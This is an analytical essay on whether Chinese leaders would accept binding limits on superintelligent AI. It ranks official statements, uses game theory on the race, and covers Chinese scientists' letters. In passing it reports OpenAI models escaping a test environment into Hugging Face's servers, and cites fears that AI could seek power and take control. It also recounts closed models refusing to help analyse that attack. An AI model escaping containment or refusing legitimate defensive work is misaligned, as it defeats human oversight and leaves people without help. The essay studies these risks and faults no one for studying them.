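# Evidence on whether China's leadership would accept binding limits on superintelligent AI

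## The objection that China would not comply, and how evidence bears on it

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, though companies in the United States and China have said that they intend to, and many researchers fear that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop such a system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed the statement. Most criticism of a ban concerns whether it is feasible, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues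 observe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), and the country critics bring up is China.

The most prominent recent version of this objection came from Donald Trump. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. Asked about it the next day, Trump said that the United States was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). A day later he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

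Others had raised this objection earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, quotes the line as typical. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded to the October 2025 statement by citing Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It said a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, who thinks Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down".

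All of these remarks except Aschenbrenner's are about the United States slowing down alone. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the point more carefully in Scripps News' *Trump and Xi set to meet in Washington*, saying that an American slowdown helps China unless both countries pull back together. Few people would dispute that, though they might dispute how much it helps. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown safe and found that nobody had a clear answer. Trump's claim counts against a *joint* limit only if we also assume that China would stay out of it or break it, and that assumption is the compliance objection.

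### Four claims in one

The objection combines four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. China would not sign. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says that China has "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced systems, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).
2. China would sign only on terms that others refuse. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety could look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to advanced chips.
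3. China would sign and cheat. Sacks again, contrasting AI with Cold War arms control: "we don't have trust and we can't verify."
4. China would sign in good faith and then fail to control its own developers, because a company, a provincial government or a military laboratory went ahead anyway. Neither Trump nor Sacks raised this one.

Refusing to sign, cheating, disagreeing over terms and having a weak regulator are separate problems, and each calls for its own evidence and remedy. Inspectors can help with cheating but not with a refusal to sign. A better offer might resolve a disagreement over terms, but it would not strengthen a weak regulator.

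The claims also conflict with each other. A government that planned to cheat would have good reason to sign, because its rivals would stop while it continued. A quick Chinese signature would therefore refute the prediction that China would refuse, but not the prediction that it would cheat. Similarly, it is hard to argue both that every Chinese laboratory is an arm of the Communist Party and that the Party could not restrain those laboratories. Beijing can also raise the same objection about the United States. Before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, a social media account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

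### What China would be complying with

The vocabulary is looser than the argument needs. Roussel and colleagues concede that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many of the studies below discuss instead, means AI roughly equal to humans across most intellectual tasks, and Chinese official texts may use the corresponding term more loosely still. "Limits" is vaguer than any of these. Governments can commit themselves to very different things, which form a rough ladder:

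| Commitment | What a government undertakes | What changes for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | To endorse a goal, such as keeping AI under human control | Nothing |
| Dialogue | To meet and discuss risks | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | To tell the other side about dangerous failures or attacks | They may have to report to their own government |
| Pacing | To slow the development of the most capable models | Their next models come later |
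| Capped training | To allow no training run above a set amount of computing power | They face a fixed ceiling |
| Prohibition | Not to build superintelligence, or systems likely to lead to it | They must abandon the goal |

The first three are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding and leave both sides free to build what they like. The last three restrict what they can build, and become binding limits when an international agreement makes them obligations. At the September summit, US and Chinese officials agreed to set up a risk dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of incidents. In *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published in War on the Rocks, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University judged that binding mutual rules were "off the table" and that neither side wanted to slow down.

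Evidence that China would accept a lower rung is therefore not evidence that it would accept a higher one. A government would agree to a hotline whether it wanted to win the race or end it. Nor does rejecting a higher rung imply rejecting a lower one, since a country that rejects prohibition may still accept a cap. The rungs are also not ordered by how hard each would be for Beijing to accept. Bresnick expects the notification channel to be little use because China finds it hard to share information and to communicate during crises. Such a government could find it harder to admit inspectors than to observe a ceiling on training, especially if the ceiling were above anything its own companies could reach.

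### Whose words count as China's

Very few people could commit China to such a limit. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. Below him is the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body. The State Council, the government's cabinet, is led by the premier and carries out Party policy through ministries such as Foreign Affairs and State Security. Because the Party outranks the government, a ministry can announce or argue for a position, but a promise to restrain a technology this important would have to come from the Party's top leaders.

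Outsiders see little of how China's leaders reach such decisions. Howard Wang's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) describes three channels of information: classified documents, internal documents in which officials and researchers may argue, and open publications. A team drafts a major document internally, leaders and other interested parties comment, and a senior body, typically the Politburo, approves the text before it circulates. Open publications therefore present the settled position without the dispute that preceded it. If no Party newspaper discusses a ban on superintelligence, then a ban is not policy, but someone in Beijing may still have proposed one.

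The Party states its settled positions in fixed phrases, called *tifa*. In 2013, for example, Party leaders changed their description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and the new word marked a change of policy. Lower officials then repeat the phrase verbatim to show loyalty. Wang warns against counting repetitions, because a phrase's importance comes from its place in Party documents. If twenty officials repeat a sentence of Xi's about human control of AI, they add no evidence beyond Xi's sentence.

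Alice Miller, who analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990, judges a comment's authority by the rank of its issuer, as The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains. By that rule, a speech by Xi or a decision of the Party's Central Committee carries the most weight. The Party's own organs come next, including its journal *Qiushi* and the *People's Daily*, where an editorial outranks a commentator's article and both outrank an ordinary report. A ministry's text or its spokesperson's statement is also official, within that ministry's remit. State-run mass-market newspapers rank well below these. Miller stresses that the *Global Times*, which foreign reporters often quote, belongs to the *People's Daily* but is a commercial paper and does not speak for it, as 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* records. The *Global Times*'s description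 of Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" was therefore weaker evidence of policy than the Foreign Ministry's milder complaint of "fearmongering".

Think tanks rank even lower as evidence of the leadership's views, and individual professors rank last. Both still deserve attention because their ideas sometimes reach the leadership. Wang traces Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" to air force theorists who had written about a "world-class air force" some years earlier. A professor's plea for limits on AI is poor evidence of what Beijing wants now. It may be an early sign of what Beijing will want later, but many such ideas go nowhere, and we can tell which is which only in hindsight.

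### Cheap talk and costly signals

A speaker's rank shows whether a statement represents the leadership, but not whether the leadership means it. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up little by making it, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that a government unwilling to accept limits would be unlikely to take, because it would have to give something up. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe public promises as a weak form of commitment that works because a state that breaks its word loses credibility. They add that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a threat to survival.

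A public statement is weak evidence of willingness if an unwilling government would probably make it too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts by giving a 30% chance that Beijing is willing to accept a binding cap on training. A senior leader then declares that AI must remain under human control. A willing government would say this 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 70% of the time, because the statement sounds responsible and commits it to nothing. In 100 such cases, 27 of the 30 willing governments and 49 of the 70 unwilling ones would make the statement. Willing governments would therefore make 27 of the 76 statements, so the observer's estimate should rise only to about 36%.

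Suppose instead that Beijing opens its largest data centres to foreign inspectors, and that a willing government would do this 40% of the time and an unwilling one 5%. Out of 100 cases, 30 of them with a willing government, inspections would occur in 12 of the willing cases and 3.5 of the unwilling ones, so the chance that Beijing is willing rises from 30% to about 77%. The inspections raise the estimate more than the speech does because a willing government is eight times as likely as an unwilling one to allow them, but only 1.3 times as likely to give the speech.

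Almost any government would make such a statement, so its absence would be more informative than its presence. By the same calculation, the chance would have fallen to about 13% if the leader had not made it. If Beijing merely failed to invite inspectors, the chance would fall only to about 21%.

An act can also be expensive without being a signal in this sense. Strict licensing of chatbots costs Chinese companies money, but a government that wanted both to police political speech and to win the race to superintelligence would impose it too, so an observer has to consider what else would explain the act. Even the inspections in the example are mainly evidence of willingness to sign, since a government that planned to cheat might open ten data centres to inspectors and hide an eleventh.

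### Two pictures of what Beijing wants

Whether China would have a reason to comply with a treaty it had signed depends on which of two standard games describes the situation. In both, two governments each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred that neither did. Each would therefore always have an incentive to break a treaty, even if it were certain that the other was complying. In an assurance game (also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt), each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

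Katzke and Futerman, who think the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, illustrate it with example payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. This is why they argue that verification, or checking that others comply, could be far from perfect and still suffice. But if the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice however much a government trusts its rival, so the dispute comes down to how much a government expects to gain by racing alone.

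The forum essay that quotes Aschenbrenner calculates how likely disaster must be before a government does better by keeping a pause than by breaking it. If both sides hold back, nothing changes, and the value is zero. A government that breaks the pause either wins or loses control of what it has built, which is a disaster for everyone. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the disaster and *p* its probability. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only when *p* is smaller than *W* / (*W* + *D*). If disaster is as bad as victory is good, *p* has to reach 50% before restraint makes sense; if it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. This cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it would be to come second, though that does affect how sure a government must be of its rival's restraint before stopping itself.

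Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a richer model. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they let the rivals differ in strength. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give an assurance game when catastrophe is between roughly 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that range both sides race, and above it each would stop even if the other did not. When one country leads, the laggard in the model is harder to restrain, because cutting corners is its chance to overtake. That counts against China signing, since China is behind.

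*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, is often cited on the other side. Its model shows how two countries can end up in a race that leaves both worse off. However, the model assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and it lets governments choose only between a normal and a faster pace. It can therefore inform questions about pacing, but not whether a ban would hold. Even so, the paper finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of being first.

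Which game describes Beijing's preferences depends on how its leaders judge the danger of superintelligence and the value of winning the race to build it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The Week, says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat and worry more that it could help to start a mass movement against the Party. A low estimate of the danger makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But China's leaders may also put a low value on winning. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington has so far promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. An assurance game would require both governments to fear the danger, and Trump has said that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", according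 to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Neither game is a good model of a government that expects neither a decisive victory nor a catastrophe. Such a government would judge a proposed limit by its effect on the country's industry and standing. On that point, Bresnick reports a suspicion in Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to lock China into second place.

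## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about limiting AI

Chinese officials have said since 2017 that AI must stay controllable, and they now say so more bluntly. The most convenient collection of their statements is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo was compiled to find signs of willingness to limit AI, so it omits most of what the same speakers said about developing AI faster, and the statements look less like offers when read with the omitted passages.

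### From the 2017 plan to the Bletchley Declaration

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 is an industrial plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its goals also include making AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" and enabling China to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. One line recommends international study of shared problems such as "robot alienation", which seems to mean machines turning against their makers. MIRI dates China's willingness to engage on global governance from this plan. That is fair if engaging means joining discussions and helping to write rules, but the plan contains no offer to limit AI development.

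At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, said that the world had to keep the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". None of the later texts comes closer to describing a halt. But Zhang asked only that people be able to stop AI. He did not propose who should have the power to stop it or what would count as a critical moment. Because he spoke for a ministry, his statement was official but could not commit the Party.

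Three months later Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative's text, the Foreign Ministry asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also supported UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but proposed no powers for it. It objected to technological barriers and to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, a complaint that fits US export controls on advanced chips.

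In November 2023 a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China, the United States and other governments endorsed a joint declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes. Loss of control is the central worry of people who fear superintelligence, so the declaration is evidence that Beijing and Washington can agree on a description of the danger. It is poor evidence that either would accept limits, because it did not oblige any government to restrain its developers.

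### Party decisions and proposals abroad, 2024 and 2025

The most authoritative document in the series contains the least about AI. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform at its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy. The decision includes an instruction to establish a system for overseeing AI safety, next to one about cybersecurity, but nothing about people losing control of machines. The Party then issued a study guide that more frankly told its members to give up growth that comes at the expense of safety, and connected AI with the fate of all humanity. Study guides explain decisions without adding to them, but Party members read them to learn what the leadership meant.

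Two months later, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the AI Safety Governance Framework. It said that AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans, much as researchers who worry about superintelligence describe the danger. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also grades risks partly by how intelligent a system is, which is the closest any of these texts comes to a capability threshold. However, the framework is advice to developers and does not require them to switch off a system that reaches the top grade.

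Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that everyone ignores. This is the statement that bears most directly on which game-theory model fits the AI race, since a government that regards the race itself as the threat has a motive to stop if others stop. Ding said that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver does not dare to accelerate, so he was recommending safety partly as a way to develop AI faster.

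Xi devoted a Politburo study session to AI in April 2025. In these sessions, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders listen to an expert and Xi sets out the Party's position. At this one, he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". Most of the published account concerned self-reliance, above all in advanced chips and basic software.

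China's proposals to other countries have a similar balance between safety and development. The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in July 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reproduces the text. Only one of its thirteen points deals mainly with safety. That point recommends "timely risk assessment", managing AI in tiers according to risk, and sharing information about safety threats. Another point mentions platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan does not mention loss of control, although the 2023 initiative and the Bletchley Declaration both dealt with it. Elsewhere it recommends that governments encourage "bold experimentation and exploration", build more data centres, support open-source communities and "reduce and remove technology barriers".

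At the same conference, Li Qiang, the premier, asked for a governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies, and did not suggest that it would police them. A year later, in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the thousand-li horse of AI"), the *People's Daily* columnist Meng Fanzhe (孟繁哲, 2026) still described China as promoting the organisation's establishment, which suggests that it was not yet operating in August 2026.

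### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the Shanghai conference himself on 17 July 2026. MIRI quotes him as saying that, with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He then called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has a fuller version of the passage and concludes that Xi has raised technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda.

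Much of the passage repeated earlier statements, so Wang's warning against counting repetitions applies. The monitoring and emergency systems come from the Politburo session, and human control comes from the 2023 initiative. Two details were newer. Xi spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks", meaning those that arise inside an AI system and those that follow from its use. The pair matches categories in version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, so a technical committee's vocabulary had reached the top leader within a year. He also named loss of control, in his own voice, as something to prevent, whereas earlier leaders' texts had usually used the milder "controllable".

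Safety was the second of the speech's four headings, alongside openness and innovation, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. Xi summarised his policy by saying that AI, "this thousand-li horse", should run both fast and steadily. The thousand-li horse is a legendary steed in Chinese proverb that covers some 500 kilometres in a day. When Zhang compared AI to a horse in 2023, his point was that people must be able to stop it, whereas Xi's is that they should ride it hard.

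The website of *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, published an explanation of the speech two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the thousand-li horse of AI run both fast and steady"). The article describes steadiness without speed as stagnation and speed without steadiness as reckless. It lists biased algorithms, filter bubbles, misuse of data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries as dangers, but not machines escaping human control. Its numerical promises are 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The speech had an explicit passage about loss of control, which this authoritative explanation reduced to ordinary regulation and foreign aid.

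### What each text commits China to

The table gives each text's wording on loss of control, or the closest substitute, and the part that comes nearest to a binding rule.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Words on loss of control | Nearest approach to a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan, July 2017 | State Council | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | A domestic goal of being able to control AI security risks by 2025 |
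| Zhang Jun at the Security Council, July 2023 | Ambassador, for the Foreign Ministry | "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" | A wish that people be able to "press the stop button" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi announced it; the Foreign Ministry published it | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Support for UN talks on an institution with unstated powers |
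| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Many governments; a vice-minister attended for China | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | A promise to go on cooperating |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | None | An instruction to set up domestic safety oversight |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 and September 2025 | Standards committee TC260 | AI might try to take control from humans (paraphrase) | Risk grades, in a voluntary document |
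| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Member of the Standing Committee | None; "reckless competition" | Readiness to discuss "robust rules" under the UN |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi | "safe, reliable and controllable" | Domestic monitoring and emergency systems |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | The Shanghai conference; the Foreign Ministry published it | None; "safety and controllability" | Encouragement to share information and recognise each other's assessments |
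| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi | "forestall loss of control" | A wish for a "consensus-based" global framework |

None of the ten bans the development of any type of system, sets a capability level at which developers must stop, requires China to tell another government about an accident, or lets outsiders check what China is doing. All ten are on the lowest rung of the ladder of commitments, the endorsement of a principle. China's leaders can be specific when they want to be. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons, but that statement was about how to use AI and did not limit how capable the systems could become.

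The United States has not offered a binding cap on its own developers either, so the lack of one in Chinese documents does not show that China is the obstacle. The ten texts also contain no refusal to accept limits. David Sacks may have had other evidence in mind when he said that China had already rejected slowing down, but these texts do not support that claim. The closest thing to a refusal comes from a lower-level source, a commentary published on the *Qiushi* website on 24 July 2026. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote that the response to the risk must never be to refuse to develop and use AI. That sentence is evidence against Chinese support for a general halt, but it does not mention superintelligence, and a government could endorse it while agreeing to a cap on the largest training runs.

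### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest official warning so far appeared in *Qiushi* in mid-November 2026, a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems until they far surpass human abilities. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the article's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Jacquesthibs also raises the possibility that the article reflects the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and points out that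 it contains no request to slow down.

Sheehan's comparison can be checked against the earlier texts. The TC260 framework has language nearly as strong, but it comes from a standards committee. Xi's speech ranks far above any article, but he mentioned loss of control without saying what would follow from it. Zhong went further in July. He retold the thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth, and he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will lose control completely. But Zhong balanced this with Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, and the piece ran on the website, which ranks below the journal.

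In early 2026 the *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026), the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and get the foundations of safety right than to rush and lead humanity into a danger from which it could not return. His statement goes further than anything reported from *Qiushi*, but it is a professor's view given in an interview. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carries a notice that the views are not necessarily the paper's own. Sheehan's comparison still holds, because the November article has both strong words and high rank, while the others have only one of the two.

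It also marks a change among *Qiushi*'s own publications. In June its sister magazine, *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), invited three scholars to discuss the rise of AI in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"). One of them, Yang Jianlei, argued that AI is a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. He said panic about machines replacing people came from a poor understanding of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. It is unclear whether he meant replacing workers or replacing humanity. By mid-July *Qiushi* had published a pen-name commentary on keeping AI subordinate to people, Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"). Then OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident probably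 did more than any argument to make the subject acceptable to discuss, since Zhong and Meng both begin with it.

Both also used the attack to criticise the United States. Zhong blamed an American policy that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Meng emphasised that closed models refused to help analyse the attack because of their safety guardrails, so Hugging Face's engineers turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A government with no intention of accepting limits would gladly publish stories like these, so they are weaker evidence of willingness. A warning that superintelligence could threaten everyone is harder to explain in this way, because it also reaches *Qiushi*'s readers among Chinese officials, which is awkward for a government that wants its own companies to build superintelligence first.

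The cautious reading also holds up, except that the article must at least be compatible with policy, because a Party journal does not publish independent opinions as a Western newspaper does. This does not mean the leadership has adopted the warning. If it had, Xi would probably repeat the phrase, or a Central Committee document would include it, and ministries would then use it too.

So far there is little sign of that. The next issue of *Qiushi*, dated 1 December, published a November 2025 speech by Xi on governing the internet. According to HK01's *習近平《求是》刊文*, a Hong Kong news report, the speech treats AI as a source of addictive design, deepfakes and leaked data. Xi gave it before the Hugging Face incident and on another subject, so the omission is weak evidence. Two weeks is also a short time for a phrase to spread. If there is still no sign of it in the next major Party document on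 technology, the cautious reading will look much better.

The Chinese term in the article, *zhineng baofa*, can mean "intelligence explosion" or a looser "intelligence burst", and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it the second way. In that sense, the article might describe rapid progress in general, without the self-improving loop that Western writers have in mind. The choice of translation affects how the danger would arise, but it doesn't change the article's warning about goals and human survival.

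Sheehan's reading concerns how strong the language is, while the cautious one concerns what policy follows from it, so both can be right. The article matters to the compliance objection mainly as some evidence of what the leadership believes, because an assurance game requires both governments to fear the danger. Kyle Chan's judgement that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat was easier to defend before November 2026 than it is now. The article does not show whether Beijing would sign any agreement.

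### Controlled by whom?

"Controllable" has at least three meanings in Chinese official writing, and only one of them concerns machines escaping human control. Industrial planners use it to describe technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Yang uses it in this sense throughout the *Red Flag Manuscripts* essay, insisting that AI development be *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", while China still depends on others for advanced training chips. Security officials apply it to AI that does not weaken the Party's hold on society.

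Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest account of the security officials' view in September 2026. He wrote in a magazine managed by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. He listed deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and incite division first. He also accused countries that lead in AI of invoking national security to justify technology controls. Thorbecke's newspaper column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that the essay does not mention human extinction and that it puts cyberthreats second to social stability. Chen ranks well above a journal's staff, and his essay came out only two months before the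 *Qiushi* article.

Xi spoke of AI under *human* control, which is hard to take as a remark about chip supply or censorship. But the ambiguity of "controllable" would matter in a treaty. If the parties promised only to keep AI "safe and controllable", Beijing could point to its licensing of chatbots, its labelling rules and its domestic chips, and claim in good faith to be complying while its laboratories trained ever more capable models. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would have to define control by what people can do to the system, such as whether they can shut it down, and would probably also need to limit training.

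Political fear could also make the Party more open to limits. A Party that worries about anything it does not direct has a reason, independent of Western arguments about extinction, to dislike a system that nobody can direct. Thorbecke thinks Beijing should work with others on the threats that both sides recognise. But censors can deal with deepfakes and rumours without American cooperation, and a government whose main worry is the public's use of AI would tighten its controls at home and keep building more powerful systems.

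### What "UN-centred" and "consensus-based" would mean for a binding rule

The Chinese texts are more consistent about procedure than about danger. The Foreign Ministry backed a UN institution in 2023, Ding offered talks under the UN in 2025, and that year's action plan treats the UN as the "main channel". Li wanted "broad consensus", and Xi wanted a "consensus-based" framework. Taken literally, these conditions would shape any limit on superintelligence, because the UN has only a few ways to make rules and most of them do not produce binding ones.

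The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on AI are recommendations. In July 2024 it adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote, and no country had to change anything. The two newer UN bodies that the action plan supports, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, can only report and discuss. The Security Council can impose obligations on every member state, but China and the United States each have a veto there. The remaining option is a treaty, which could set a hard limit with inspections but would bind only the countries that joined it. The countries negotiating the treaty would choose its decision-making rules.

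Consensus in UN practice usually means that nobody formally objects. If all 193 members took part and each independently had a 99% chance of not objecting, the chance of no objection would be about 14% (0.99^193). Governments don't decide independently, and powerful ones pressure the others, so the true odds could be much better. But requiring consensus would let countries with no prospect of building superintelligence veto a limit on it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. India blocked that treaty in Geneva, and it opened for signature only because its supporters took it to the General Assembly.

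Zeng, by contrast, told the *People's Daily* that the world needs an efficient international body with the power to get things done, and that the countries with the most advanced technology carry a special responsibility. Such a body would be closer to an inspectorate than to a forum. The leaders have not taken up the idea in their texts.

The other recurring conditions are equality and sovereignty. Meng wrote that every country, large or small, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and the action plan asks for respect for national sovereignty and "developmental differences". A limit that let the United States keep its present models but stopped everyone else from matching them would not meet the equality condition. The same limit for every country, set above what Chinese companies can reach, might meet it. Sovereignty need not rule out inspections, because a state exercises its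 sovereignty when it agrees to them, but Beijing would want to consent to any inspectors and negotiate the terms.

Beijing's insistence on the UN and on consensus would also suit a government that did not want to be bound. Beijing can publicly support strong rules while the procedure prevents their adoption, and if the talks fail, the country that objects gets the blame. But the same conditions would suit a government that sincerely wanted limits and feared that Washington would write them alone. Distinguishing the two would require seeing whether Beijing keeps to the procedure when a quicker route is open. In September 2026 it agreed to a bilateral risk dialogue and an incident channel with the United States, outside the UN, so it is willing to make exceptions, at least for measures that do not restrict its developers.

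## What Chinese scientists have signed, and their influence on policy

No official Chinese text offers to limit what China's developers may build, but several of China's best-known AI scientists have signed calls for such limits. Their signatures are relevant to the compliance objection only if the scientists asked for something a government could refuse and the leadership listens to them.

### The two letters of 2023

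In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. MIRI lists Zeng Yi, the scientist whom the *People's Daily* later interviewed about superintelligence, among the signatories. Huang Tiejun also signed, according to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory.

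Huang no longer seems to support pauses. In a 2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram finds implausible, and said the right response to danger was to speed up defences rather than hold the technology back. A 2023 signature is therefore a poor guide to what a signatory wants now.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the second text, a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Zeng signed it along with other Chinese academics and business leaders. The statement calls for no specific action, so a government that rejected every limit on AI could also endorse it.

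### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings of scientists and policy experts, most of them from China and the West. Two of the four founders work at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu. The other two are Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor. Participants negotiate a joint statement at each meeting, so a signature means more than one on an open letter, whose signatories cannot change the wording.

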